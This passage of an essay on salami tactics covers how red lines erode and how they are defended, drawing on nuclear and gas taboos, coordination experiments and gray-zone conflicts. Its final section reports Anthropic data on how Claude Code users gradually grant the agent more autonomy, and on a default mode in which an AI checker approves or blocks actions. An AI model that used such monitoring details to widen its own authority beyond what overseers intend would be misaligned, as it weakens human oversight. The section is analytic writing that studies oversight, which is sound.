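| No gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Gas only on soldiers, only in defence, only after a warning | Yes |
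| No American bombing north of the Yalu | Only airfields, only a few miles in | Yes, against Pusan, Japan or ships at sea |
| No nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or Afghanistan | Only small ones, only on troops, only on one bridge | No, though an ally might have |

Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint in using gas during the Second World War. All the European participants had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war, but in Isegoria's extracts Schelling denies that this accounts for their restraint. He thought the protocol only supplied an agreement that each side could keep as long as the other did. He also wrote that nobody used gas in that war, which overlooks Japan's use of it in China. Italy had used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, after signing the protocol. Neither China nor Ethiopia had gas to retaliate with, and the simplicity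 of "no gas" did not protect them.

In this case, fear explains why Germany and Britain kept to a limit, and simplicity explains why they kept to that particular one. Each feared what the other would do without a limit, and a limit with no exceptions for defence or for warnings was the only one they could share without negotiating. A government that relies on the line needs both.

Fear of retaliation explains only some of the restraint countries have shown with nuclear weapons. Schelling attributed American and Soviet restraint towards each other to the prospect of a nuclear reply. In the other cases he discussed, a nuclear power was fighting a country that had no nuclear weapons, so fear of a reply in kind from the enemy could not have been the reason. Britain did not use nuclear weapons in the Falklands War, for example, nor did Israel against Egyptian forces at the Suez Canal in 1973.

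Governments also had other possible reasons not to use nuclear weapons. North Korea and North Vietnam had a nuclear-armed ally in the Soviet Union. American allies objected in advance, as Attlee did. Nuclear weapons may also have had little military use against guerrillas in Afghan valleys. Schelling's best evidence is that governments did not use nuclear weapons and that people did not talk about using them, but several explanations fit that evidence equally well. The tradition of non-use probably had some effect in wars that nuclear powers lost, given how much they had at stake, but nobody has measured how much. It also remains untested in the hardest case. Schelling warned that a military emergency might tempt one of two nuclear-armed neighbours, such as India and Pakistan, to try a limited use, and there is no precedent for what would happen next.

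### When there are many defenders

Each government in these cases could decide alone whether to respond. When a population faces its own ruler, a response works only if enough people join it, which Schelling saw as another problem of coordination. If a regime can easily destroy the leaders of a revolt, only large numbers give protection, so people need a signal clear enough that each can be sure the others have read it the same way.

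The political scientist Barry Weingast modeled this problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler can profit by violating citizens' rights, and citizens can stop him only by acting together. The simplest version has two groups, A and B. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to make the sacrifice of resisting. If both resist, the ruler loses. If only one does, its sacrifice achieves nothing. The numbers below are invented to show the structure, and in each row a higher number is better for the party concerned.

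| What the ruler does | Who resists | Ruler gets | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects both groups | Nobody | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Robs both | Nobody | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Robs both | Only A | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Robs both | A and B | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Robs A and gives B a share | Nobody | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Robs A and gives B a share | Only A | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Robs A and gives B a share | A and B | 0 | 7 | 7 |

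If the ruler robs both groups at once, each wants to resist if the other does, since 7 is better than 2, but is afraid to resist alone, since 1 is worse than 2. A shared signal is enough to get them to act together. When he robs only A, a signal is no longer enough. B gets 9 by standing aside and 7 by helping, so B stands aside, and A cannot succeed alone. The ruler collects 6, instead of the 2 he would have collected by respecting both groups. Next year he can rob B and give A a share, and A has no more reason to be loyal than B did. After two years each group has 11, instead of the 16 it would have had if the ruler had respected them both.

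This is slicing by victim, as with the small faiths in Alexander's example, though here no group loses its power to resist.

B may reconsider if it looks further ahead. It loses 2 this year by helping A. Suppose that a defeated ruler never tries again, while a successful one next year robs either B, with probability p, or A again. If he is not stopped, B will have 9 − 7p on average next year, compared with 8 if it had helped to stop him. Looking one year ahead, B gains from helping only if the difference, 7p − 1, is more than 2, so it must think its chance of being next is more than about 43 per cent. Over a longer future, a smaller chance would be enough.

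Even so, A and B must see the same act as a breach. If B believes the ruler has merely collected a tax that A owed, it has no reason to think the ruler will target it next. Weingast argued that citizens find it hard to resolve such disagreements by themselves. In his account, democracy is stable when officials have an interest in respecting limits, which they do when they expect everyone to resist a breach against anyone. He applied the argument to the Glorious Revolution in England in 1688, when Parliament and its allies replaced one king with another.

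A written rule can help by settling in advance what counts as a breach. In *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) ask why the United States constitution has lasted more than two centuries when most national constitutions last less than two decades. They argue that a durable constitution lowers the stakes of politics, gives citizens focal points for coordinating against officials who overstep, and can adapt over time. Their example is the Takings Clause, which requires the federal government to compensate people whose property it takes. Citizens can check fairly easily whether the government has paid. Lower stakes and adaptability bear on why people go on accepting a constitution, which a focal point does not guarantee. Adaptability also has a drawback for defenders, since someone using salami tactics can ask them to amend any rule they have the power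 to change.

Economists have tested Weingast's situation in the laboratory. Cason and Mui had a leader decide whether to take from other players, who could stop the leader only by resisting together. When those players could not communicate, leaders left them alone only 7 per cent of the time. When the players could send each other messages about whether they meant to resist, the figure rose to between 25 and 37 per cent, depending on the kind of communication. This is a large effect for messages that bound nobody, but leaders still took the money in most rounds. In a later experiment, Cason and Mui had small groups make each decision instead of individuals, and let the same players meet repeatedly. Groups acting as leaders divided and conquered as often as individual leaders had, and groups acting as subordinates resisted as often as individuals had. So committees may do no better than individuals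 in this situation.

### When defenders want slightly different lines

In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested how well people can coordinate by using whatever stands out as a shared signal. In one game, whose instructions are in the paper's web appendix, players were asked to imagine being randomly matched with a University of Chicago student. Each would go to one of two Chicago skyscrapers, and they would earn money only if they chose the same one. In the symmetric version, both players earned the same amount. In the asymmetric version, one player earned slightly more if they met at one building, and the other earned slightly more if they met at the other.

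When the payoffs were equal, players usually coordinated on the building with the more prominent name. The names helped much less once the payoffs differed even slightly, and players often chose different buildings. Meeting at either building was still worth far more to each player than the extra payoff for meeting at the preferred one. But each now had to consider the payoffs as well as the names, and wonder whether the other was doing the same.

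Schelling's own results contain a hint of this. He asked 40 people to claim a share of $100, with nothing for either player if their two claims came to more than $100, and 36 of them wrote down $50. A random pair would both have written $50 about 81 per cent of the time. In his heads-or-tails game, one player got $3 and the other $2 if both chose heads, and the reverse if both chose tails. Sixteen of the 22 players on one side chose heads, as did 15 of the 22 on the other. A random pair with one player from each side would have matched about 58 per cent of the time, only a little better than tossing coins.

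The theory of games offers a benchmark for how badly this can go. Suppose that one player gets a at the first building and b at the second, and that the other player's payoffs are the reverse. If each player chooses at random, with chances set so that the other has no reason to prefer either building, they meet with probability

2ab / (a + b)²

which is 48 per cent for payoffs of 3 and 2 and very close to 50 per cent when the payoffs are nearly equal. Economists call this the mixed equilibrium, and at that point the famous name has stopped helping altogether.

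Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger stakes improved coordination when the two players' payoffs were equal. When payoffs were unequal, larger stakes made no difference, and players coordinated about as often as the mixed equilibrium predicts. Other experimenters have found that making the players' common interest highly visible improves coordination, but that the conflict between their interests still reduces it.

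These are games between strangers who meet once and cannot communicate, whereas people defending a real limit usually can. The results therefore weigh most heavily against the belief that defenders who roughly agree will rally to the obvious line when the time comes. If one group would slightly prefer a different line, the defenders should agree on one beforehand. Parravano and Poulsen's result suggests that a serious threat will not resolve the disagreement.

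### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Defenders may also disagree because nobody can tell them where the harm begins. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Players in groups of ten exchanged non-binding pledges, and then each could buy chips for a common pool. In some groups, everyone knew that the pool had to reach 150 chips or each of them would lose €15. In others, the required number could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the players learned it only afterwards.

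Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Groups that did not know it contributed too little and were almost certain to suffer the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did little harm when the threshold was known.

The incentives explain why. Each player's last few chips cost €1 each. If the group is heading for exactly 150 and everyone knows that it needs 150, a player who keeps back one chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100, contributing one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the player who contributes it, so he keeps his euro. It would be worth €1.50 to the group of ten, so they would all be better off if they all contributed.

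In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed, in stages, the range in which the tipping point might lie. Groups almost always failed while the range was wide and often succeeded once it was narrow enough, with no smooth improvement in between. The change should come when the range is roughly 15 chips wide, because a €15 loss spread over 15 chips makes each chip worth €1 to the person who buys it, which is enough for an expensive chip to pay for itself.

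One solution is to set the limit at a visible point well short of the danger, so that nobody has to find exactly where the danger begins. Schelling's parent did this by forbidding the child to go into the water at all, although a child would not drown at the edge.

When defenders put the line well short of the danger, crossing it no longer brings a natural penalty, so they have to impose one themselves. In the experiment, a group that fell one chip short of a known threshold lost its money automatically, whereas a child who gets his feet wet suffers nothing unless his parent acts.

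### Six tests for a line

Taken together, the cases and the experiments suggest six things to ask about any proposed limit.

1. Is it all-or-none? Anybody should be able to say which side of the line an act falls on without measuring an amount. A ban on gas passes. A cap of ten bombs does not, and neither does the $1,000 spending limit of the purchasing agent in the imaginary firm, because someone can always propose a slightly higher figure.

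2. Can everyone see a breach? A gas attack gives itself away. It is much harder to tell when a military adviser has become a combatant, and the United States has long warned its military aid staff against doing anything that others could take for fighting. Where breaches are hard to see, a slicer can probe and deny it.

3. Did the line stand out before the dispute began? The 38th parallel is only a line of latitude, but it was on everybody's map and became a natural place for the Korean War to settle. *Arms and Influence* also mentions a time when the United States needed an understanding with its enemies too quickly for diplomacy, and had to take over a convention it had never signed or do without. If one side invents a line in the middle of a quarrel, the other will see it as a demand.

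4. Do the defenders agree on it? They need to agree that the same act counts as a breach even when it harms only some of them, and to have settled any small differences of preference in advance.

5. Can the defenders afford to respond? In 1955 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that if the Soviet Union invaded a country under American protection, the United States should destroy a Soviet city of appropriate size and accept the loss of an American one in return. Few governments would carry out such a threat over a small trespass. In late 1964, when Syrian artillery that had often shelled Israeli outposts fired on civilians, Israel replied with aircraft where it had previously used ground fire. That was a clear step up, and it was within Israel's means.

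6. Does keeping the line cost little enough to last? Soldiers have traditionally despised poison, by Schelling's account, so generals gave up little when they left gas alone. Staying behind the Yalu in 1950 would have meant, for China, letting an American army take over its neighbour.

The list is a judgment about the evidence, and nobody has tested the six together. Some are easier to satisfy than others. A government can meet the third by announcing a red line years ahead, and may meet the fourth by patient negotiation. But to have a response they can bear to carry out, defenders have to build and maintain the capacity for it, as NATO did with its conventional forces in the 1960s.

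The sixth test differs from the others because its answer can change while the line stays the same. In 1945 the only nuclear weapons were bombs that destroyed cities, so a government that refused to use them gave up little on the battlefield. Fifteen years later an army could have small ones suited to sinking a submarine or stopping a column of tanks, so keeping the same rule meant giving up more.

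## How a line is worn away, and how it can be defended

Small nuclear weapons made an old restraint harder to keep. A line can also be weakened on purpose. A challenger may test it with trespasses he can disown, go around it where it doesn't clearly apply, or break it when hardly anybody minds. He may change the situation so thoroughly that nobody could accept the consequences of reversing it, or press so slowly that the defender never finds a clear moment to object. Defenders have an answer to each of these tactics, though most are expensive or awkward to keep up.

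### Trespasses that a slicer can disown

During the Cold War, Western convoys reached West Berlin by motorway through East Germany. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling pointed out that an East German official who held up traffic might really have missed his instructions, and that a vehicle blocking the lane might really have broken down. A deliberate probe of Western rights would have looked the same, so whoever ordered it could easily have disowned it.

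Soviet-bloc governments sent "volunteers" into foreign conflicts for a similar reason. Schelling compared this to sneaking under a fence instead of climbing over it. An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks calls North Korea a classic example of probing. Its forces have repeatedly used limited violence that was unlikely to make the alliance between South Korea and the United States retaliate. Every incident that goes unpunished makes the alliance's promise look a little weaker.

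A denial can help an aggressor even when few people believe it. In Crimea in 2014, men in unmarked uniforms set up checkpoints and seized government buildings. President Putin suggested that they were local self-defence groups who might have bought their uniforms in shops, and only later admitted that Russian servicemen had backed them. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass says he thinks these explanations failed to convince most observers, but that such excuses give arguments to people in the rival government who would prefer to let the matter go.

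A defender that punished every doubtful incident would exhaust itself and sometimes punish honest mistakes. Schelling suggested that it might instead gain a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable. A government that can't maintain a reliable tripwire along the whole line can place a few booby traps at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slicer gains 1 from each unpunished probe, and that the defender punishes one probe in ten, making the slicer lose 20. Over ten probes, the slicer gains 9 and loses 20, while the defender acts only once.

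In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the United States sent tanks to hold Berlin, and Khrushchev's colleagues chorused the word "automatically". Schelling doubted that a government with a duty to look responsible could keep up such an appearance of impulsiveness. Courts and regulators would find it harder still, because they have to treat like cases alike. They can use a tamer extension of Schelling's idea, choosing at random which cases to inspect, as tax authorities do with audits, and then applying the same published penalty to every breach they find.

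Another defense is to remove the aggressor's excuse by exposing who is responsible. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016), the historian Hal Brands gives the example of flight MH17, the airliner that crashed in Ukraine in 2014. Firm evidence that Russian-backed separatists were responsible cleared the way for harsher sanctions on Russia. Maass similarly advises governments to hold a state accountable for the groups it sponsors. Exposure alone doesn't reverse the aggressor's gains, so it mostly helps defenders who already have a workable response.

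### Gaps in the line

Someone using salami tactics may not need to cross a line if they can find a place it doesn't cover. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, described international crises as contests in which one state sets red lines and its rival looks for ways to gain ground without crossing them or openly firing on the other side. He collected the cases since 1918 in which a state seized part of another's territory by fait accompli, and found that two-thirds of the seizures targeted a gray area. These were either islands awkwardly located between two countries or stretches of border whose course was unclear.

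Altman concluded that gray areas make a seizure more likely to succeed without a war, and therefore more common. The two-thirds figure alone can't establish that, because states tend to quarrel over places whose ownership is unclear and would probably target them often even if seizing them were no safer. The data also suggest that repeated slicing of territory is rare. Since 1918, only a few states have repeatedly taken land from the same neighbour in peacetime, among them Germany in the 1930s and several claimants to the Spratly Islands.

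Islands give the clearest evidence that some seizures are safer than others. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman, 2018) counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918. Only one, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands, led to a war, and no third country fired a shot to defend any of the victims. Faits accomplis in general are more dangerous, and the American army officer Brandon Colas notes in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* that they frequently end in armed conflict. By Altman's account, nuclear powers had fought each other only twice up to 2018, over the river island of Zhenbao in 1969 and at Kargil in Kashmir in 1999.

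Altman identified four weaknesses that make a red line vulnerable.

| Weakness | What is wrong with the line | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Nothing distinguishes it from nearby alternatives | A spending cap of $1,000 |
| Imprecise | Nobody can say exactly where it runs | A mountain border that two states map differently |
| Incomplete | It blocks one route to a result and leaves another open | A ban on separating plutonium that ignores enriched uranium |
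| Unverifiable | A slicer can cross it without the defender finding out | A ban on enriching uranium in a country that admits no inspectors |

It is easy to miss that a line is incomplete, because it can be conspicuous, all-or-none and simple to monitor and still leave the slicer another way to get what he wants. The border between the two Koreas is an example. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Persistent Problems with the Gray Zone and an Old Way Forward* (2019) contrasts it with Doklam, a poorly marked spot where the borders of China, India and Bhutan meet. In 2017, several hundred Indian soldiers entered territory there that China claimed, and India and China settled the matter peacefully. If several hundred North Korean soldiers crossed the Demilitarized Zone, they would probably start a battle. The zone therefore protects South Korea well against the gradual loss of land, but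 it doesn't stop North Korea from using limited violence in other ways.

The obvious defence is to close loopholes in advance. Schelling wrote that when deterrence fails, it is usually because the other side thought it saw a loophole the American government had left itself. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, closed one by moving a large part of his best troops to the small island of Quemoy. He could hardly have evacuated them under fire, so if the Communists attacked, his army would have to fight and the United States would probably have to help. Schelling suspected that by 1958 the American government regretted being committed to the island's defence but had no graceful way out.

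Altman recommends *tripwires*, which are small forces stationed where an attacker can't take the ground without fighting them, as in West Berlin. A tripwire doesn't have to be able to win, because its government would find an attack on its soldiers much harder to overlook than an unopposed seizure. Altman warned that a clear declaration of policy is "no panacea", since the attacker can still take the place and bet that nobody will fight to recover it. He thought that Japan's lack of a force on the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, was a serious vulnerability, and that Japan would gradually lose the chance to correct it as China grew. He advised governments that evacuate an outpost in the Spratlys because of a storm to return without delay, before China moved in.

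Maass has less faith in tripwires, because they depend on the defender's will to intervene afterwards, and attackers who use salami tactics choose targets for which that will is weak. He prefers forces that can defend the territory themselves, and says that the battalions NATO decided in 2016 to send to Poland and the Baltic states could do this. Altman also has doubts about tripwires, because putting troops on disputed ground can itself be a provocation. It also isn't obvious whose troops to send, since allied soldiers may not be enough to deter the attacker and sending American ones may not be worth the risk.

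Yoel Guzansky, who examined the red lines that the United States and Israel set for Iran and Syria, warns that very exact lines can let an adversary work out when the defender will act and get round the line while technically obeying it. He argues that a vaguer line can also deter, provided it isn't a bluff. The best choice probably depends on how many ways there are to get round the line. A government can close the gap on an island by putting a garrison there, but a nuclear programme offers so many routes to a weapon that any fixed list of banned steps is likely to miss one.

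### Breaking a line where it hardly matters

In his Nobel lecture, Schelling drew on a history by McGeorge Bundy to describe how John Foster Dulles and the rest of the Eisenhower administration tried to end the tradition of not using nuclear weapons. In February 1953 Dulles told the National Security Council that it should break down the "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. In October he said that the administration must somehow remove the taboo on using them. A few weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy document under which, if war came, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Six months after that, American officials told a closed NATO meeting to treat nuclear weapons as having become conventional.

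The announcements had little effect on the taboo. Schelling argued that a convention people hold in their minds can be harder to destroy than one on paper.

An actual nuclear explosion might have done more to wear away the line, especially where most people would have forgiven it. In 1954, when Vietnamese forces besieged the French at Dien Bien Phu, American officials discussed using atomic bombs to save them. Bundy suggested that Dulles and Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also hoped that using the bomb there would help make it internationally acceptable. Schelling guessed that Dulles saw another opportunity at Quemoy. American forces could have used short-range nuclear weapons purely in defence, against invading troops at sea or on beaches with no civilians nearby, and European allies might have approved, but the Chinese did not invade.

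In this technique, the slicer deliberately crosses the line when doing so causes little harm, or even does some good, so that the line is gone by the time crossing it would do great harm. This can backfire. The United States had made a show of sending nuclear artillery to Taiwan, and Schelling thought that if it had then let the island fall without using these weapons, the taboo on using them would have become far stronger.

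Defending a line means holding it even on trivial occasions, as opponents of nuclear weapons did several times. The *neutron bomb* is a small nuclear weapon whose radiation kills people beyond the range where its blast does much damage. Critics argued in the 1960s, and again under President Carter in the 1970s, that such a mild weapon would tempt armies to use it where they would not use others, and would blur the line against using any nuclear weapon. Carter held off producing it. President Reagan ordered production in 1981 but kept the weapons in the United States.

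The same reasoning applied to explosions with no military purpose. Engineers proposed using nuclear charges to dig harbours, cut new river beds in northern Russia and make a bypass canal for the Nile. By Schelling's account, the decisive objection was that these projects would get the world used to nuclear explosions. In the 1970s somebody proposed generating clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns and using the steam. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously dismiss the idea without argument, as if the objection were too obvious to state.

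There was some reason to worry about exceptions for harmless purposes, because a purpose is easy to claim and hard to check. When India tested its first nuclear device in 1974, it described the test as a peaceful explosion.

Holding the line on such trivial occasions usually means giving up a real benefit. Rejecting the caverns meant losing a possible source of clean power, and the defender had to justify this by pointing to a danger that the caverns themselves did not pose. Schelling thought the argument against the neutron bomb was surely valid, but he left open whether it should be decisive. The argument seems strongest when the line protects against a catastrophe and the tempting exceptions are few. If a line denies people something useful every day, its defenders have to refuse one harmless request after another, and people might reasonably decide to drop the line altogether.

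### Facts that are costly to undo

The disguised soldiers in Crimea quickly cut it off from the rest of Ukraine and seized the parliament, the airports and the military bases. Ukraine's interim government was fragile and had no American military support. It feared that sending reinforcements would give Russia an excuse for a wider invasion, so it told its personnel not to resist. Soon anybody who wanted Crimea back would have had to fight Russia for it, and President Obama said, "We don't need a war."

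In Maass's formal model, a slicer wants to reach this stage quickly because a defender has little reason to mount a response that probably won't work. Once the chance of reversal is gone, retaliation can only punish. It may be satisfying, but Maass warns that it can also escalate a conflict.

Maass therefore recommends that defenders do most of their work before a move happens. The rebels at Baton Rouge in 1810 and the soldiers in Crimea two centuries later both caught the local authorities unprepared. A defender can prepare to spot a move early, fortify the places that matter most, and plan how to delay an invader from consolidating control. He advises doing some of this openly, to persuade the slicer that the attempt will fail.

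He wants governments to prepare responses short of war, including economic measures, cyber operations, precise strikes and faits accomplis of their own in some unconnected place. Altman gives an example of a counter-move. If China seized only the largest of the Senkaku Islands, Japan could occupy the smaller ones that were still empty, instead of choosing between attacking the Chinese and merely protesting.

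Sanctions on Russia show the limits of a punishment that arrives late. They did serious damage, but Maass thinks Putin probably expected something milder. Oil stayed at around $100 a barrel into August 2014, and the sanctions hurt much more after the price fell. Putin could weigh the sanctions against a secure naval base at Sevastopol, a halt to Ukraine's progress towards NATO, and a rise of about 20 points in his approval rating. Someone using salami tactics can only weigh the punishment he foresees, so a defender has to make its response credible in advance to deter him.

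Threatening to undo an accomplished fact is even harder. At his Senate confirmation hearing in January 2017, Rex Tillerson, the incoming American secretary of state, said that China would have to stop building islands and that the United States would not allow it access to those it had built. Altman used the statement to illustrate the danger of relying too much on threats. China already had the islands, so if it ignored the demand, the United States would have had to start the confrontation.

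Maass admits that his advice leaves governments with a dilemma. Slicers usually aim at things their rivals care about only moderately, which nobody wants to pay to fortify. He advises leaders to take measures in advance to defend what they judge worth protecting, and to be sceptical that distant threats of war will protect the rest.

A defender should be careful not to suggest that it will protect something it won't. The United States had no clear obligation to prevent the Berlin Wall, but its earlier claims about East Berlin had led some people to expect that it would act, and it lost some credibility when it let the wall go up. Schelling thought the wall would have embarrassed the Americans less if nobody had expected them to act. He added that it is difficult to get out of a commitment afterwards, because if a government could cancel its promises simply by announcing it, they would have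 been worthless to begin with.

### Pressure with no decisive day

Landlords rarely throw out a tenant they want gone. Schelling noted that they do better to turn off the water and electricity and wait, because the tenant then chooses the day he leaves. A blockade works the same way. It does little on the first day and not much more on the second, and there is no single moment when the besieger clearly causes a disaster or the besieged must strike back. President Truman used this kind of pressure to get French troops out of Italy in 1945, so defenders can use it too. Small breaches of a truce can also grow for years without any one being large enough to end it.

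The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 by cutting the road, rail and water routes to the city. The Western powers could have sent an armed column up the motorway, but then they would have had to start the fighting. Instead they flew in food and coal for most of a year. This forced the Soviet Union to make the decision it had tried to avoid, because its forces could stop the flights only by shooting at unarmed planes. They never did, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

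Most defenders under slow pressure have no option like an airlift. Their best general defence may be to judge the total taken so far instead of the latest step. This is an inference from the cases. Neither Schelling nor Maass puts it in these words, though Maass comes close when he urges governments to identify where a series of faits accomplis might reach a core interest.

The invented figures below show what keeping a running total of losses can and can't achieve. Each step takes 2 from the defender. Responding uses up 10, and if it succeeds, it restores everything the steps have taken so far. For simplicity, the figures leave out future losses.

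| Steps taken | Total lost | Expected recovery if reversal always works half the time | Expected recovery if each step makes reversal 3 points less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 16 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| 11 | 22 | 11.0 | 3.7 |

A defender who looks only at the latest step never sees more than 1 to recover, so it never responds. If reversal stays equally likely, a defender who adds up the steps will respond at the eleventh, when it can expect to recover 11 by giving up 10. But if every step makes reversal less likely, the expected recovery never gets much above 4, so giving up 10 is never worthwhile. A response that required giving up only 4 would be worthwhile from the seventh step to the ninth. After that, the defender has lost more but is too unlikely to get it back.

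So a defender has to add up its losses early and on a fixed schedule, while it is still practical to reverse them. It also has to measure them from a starting point that doesn't change. The purchasing officer in the imaginary firm could write down in January what the agent may do, and compare every later request with that list instead of with last month's settings. People can still argue about the right starting date, and a large total doesn't prove harm, since the changes may have been useful. But the comparison would at least let the firm consider the whole change in one meeting, which it didn't do when it approved each small step separately.

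### The gray zone and its critics

In practice, rivals combine these methods. *Mastering the Gray Zone* (Mazarr, 2015) defines gray-zone strategy as the pursuit of political aims through integrated campaigns that stay below the level of open war. These campaigns rely mostly on non-military tools and move gradually towards their goals instead of seeking a quick result. The leading example is the South China Sea, where China poured millions of tons of sand and concrete onto submerged reefs to make artificial islands, and backed its claims with propaganda, economic pressure and large numbers of fishing vessels.

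Mazarr treated the idea as an old one, since Greek city-states had used proxies and subversion against one another. He thought it deserved more attention because China, Russia and Iran seemed to be using it extensively, the consequences of open aggression had become so severe, and cyber weapons and large coast guards had made the approach more effective.

Elkus (2015), in *Abandon All Hope, Ye Who Enter Here*, replied that the concept of the gray zone was neither new nor useful. Hitler's Germany had combined propaganda, subversion and limited seizures in the 1930s while staying below the point at which Britain and France would fight. Elkus also questioned the claim that states use such methods because nuclear weapons make war too dangerous. Russia, for example, may feel free to act in Ukraine because its nuclear weapons protect it. He objected to treating gray-zone methods as the speciality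 of states that want to change the international order, since the United States, Britain and France had all used similar methods while defending it. He worried that strategists would spend their time naming an enemy's behaviour instead of working out the goals behind it.

In the 2016 Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, Brands accepted part of this criticism. He noted that one prominent article had grouped the Islamic State and Boko Haram, whose violence was open and often theatrical, with China's careful expansion at sea. A concept that covers both is too broad to explain either, but he thought Mazarr's narrower definition could make the concept useful.

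The institute's 2019 essay on the subject found that the term "gray zone" was being used even more loosely. Analysts had by then applied it to the occupation of an entire country and to letting Canada buy equipment for monitoring the sea. The essay also argues that a gray-zone act need not be small. China set up an outpost on Mischief Reef in 1994 without starting a war, but a similar outpost on one of the Senkaku Islands would almost certainly give cause for one. The essay proposes judging an act by its risk of setting off fighting, and reserving the term for acts with a moderate risk. By that standard, the annexation of Crimea falls outside the gray zone because the danger of war was high from the start.

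Using the risk of fighting as the test has a drawback for defenders. If a defender is known never to respond, there is hardly any risk of fighting, so anything a rival takes from it would count as ordinary politics. But the essay is right about size. Whether a step is small enough to get past a defender depends on how much the defender values what it would lose and how well it can respond, and an outsider can't judge either from the step alone.

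### Whether the defences have worked

The case for optimism is that slicing provokes resistance. Mazarr argued that gray-zone campaigns tend to draw a reaction from other states that cancels out a significant share of the gains. Brands wrote that China's conduct in the South China Sea drove many countries in the region closer to Washington, helped revive the US-Philippine alliance, and encouraged Japan to adopt a more assertive defence policy. Russia's actions in Ukraine similarly gave NATO a new sense of purpose. Brands credited much of the backlash to deliberate work by the United States and its allies, and he thought it was too early to tell whether the campaigns had paid off.

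None of this recovered what the defenders had lost. China seized Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012, although the Philippine navy had sent its flagship there, and by 2016 Brands judged that China's gradual pressure had strengthened its military position in the area. The resistance may have made further steps harder, but nobody can observe how many more China would have taken without it, so we can't tell whether it worked or came too late.

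In *Legal Deterrence by Denial*, Maass (2025) cites two cases of these methods still in use: China uses commercial fishing vessels to disrupt its neighbours' activities in the South China Sea, and Belarus helps migrants enter the European Union illegally. He proposes a defence in three steps. States would first agree on a legal definition of gray-zone aggression, to give them a shared basis for acting together. They would then make its particular methods crimes, which would put pressure on the people who carry them out and force their governments to spend more or give up. Finally, they would share intelligence and police work across borders to identify those responsible sooner.

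The proposal's success would depend on states that have not yet agreed to it. Maass himself pointed out four years earlier that international law already prohibited conquest when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and when Russia took Crimea. The new plan relies less on punishing a state afterwards and more on making each small act harder to carry out.

Maass also argues that international law helped to create the gray zone. Because the law draws a fairly clear line at armed force, states that want to gain ground without a war know what to stay below. Brands found this encouraging, since states would not bother with disguise and small steps if the prohibition on open aggression had no effect. A legal definition of gray-zone aggression would also draw a line, and some states would learn to stay just below it. The definition could still help defenders if the acts below the new line did them less damage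 than the acts below the old one.

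## How companies and users widen AI's authority

Most of the authority that AI systems have gained so far came from people who only wanted to finish a piece of work, whereas a state that takes its neighbour's territory slice by slice usually has some idea of what it wants. The best measurements come from Claude Code, a programming agent, because Anthropic can see how often users let the agent act without asking them first.

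### What users do as they gain experience

Until August 2026, Claude Code's standard setting made the user approve each action, though anyone could switch on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on samples of about half a million Claude Code sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rose gradually to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Anthropic interpreted the gradual rise as a steady build-up of trust.

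Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concluded that experienced users were still paying attention but had changed how they supervised. They had moved from approval to veto on the ladder of delegation.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they first appear. Anthropic sorted them by reason: in 32 per cent, users supplied missing context or corrections; in 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 7 per cent, users had enough help to carry on alone. Few of these interruptions seem to have been made to stop a dangerous act.

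The figures for each level of experience also come from different groups of users. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been readier to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic adds that it sees only its own customers, that most of its strongest findings concern one product for programmers, and that Claude did the classifying. The study therefore shows that the most experienced users delegate most, but not how much of that is due to experience.

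Users had good reason to delegate. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The longest stretches of unattended work grew smoothly, without the jumps at each model release that would be expected if the models' ability were the only limit. Anthropic inferred that its existing models could already handle more freedom than users gave them.

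People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. Claude partly made up for this by stopping to ask questions, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is useful, but it also gives the agent more authority, because the agent increasingly decides when to consult a person.

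### When the company changes the default

Anthropic then made the change for everyone who had not chosen a setting. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans would run in a mode in which a second AI system checks each action, letting safe ones through and blocking risky ones. The user has to step in only if Claude asks, or if the checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In October the company said it would extend the arrangement to most of its Claude apps.

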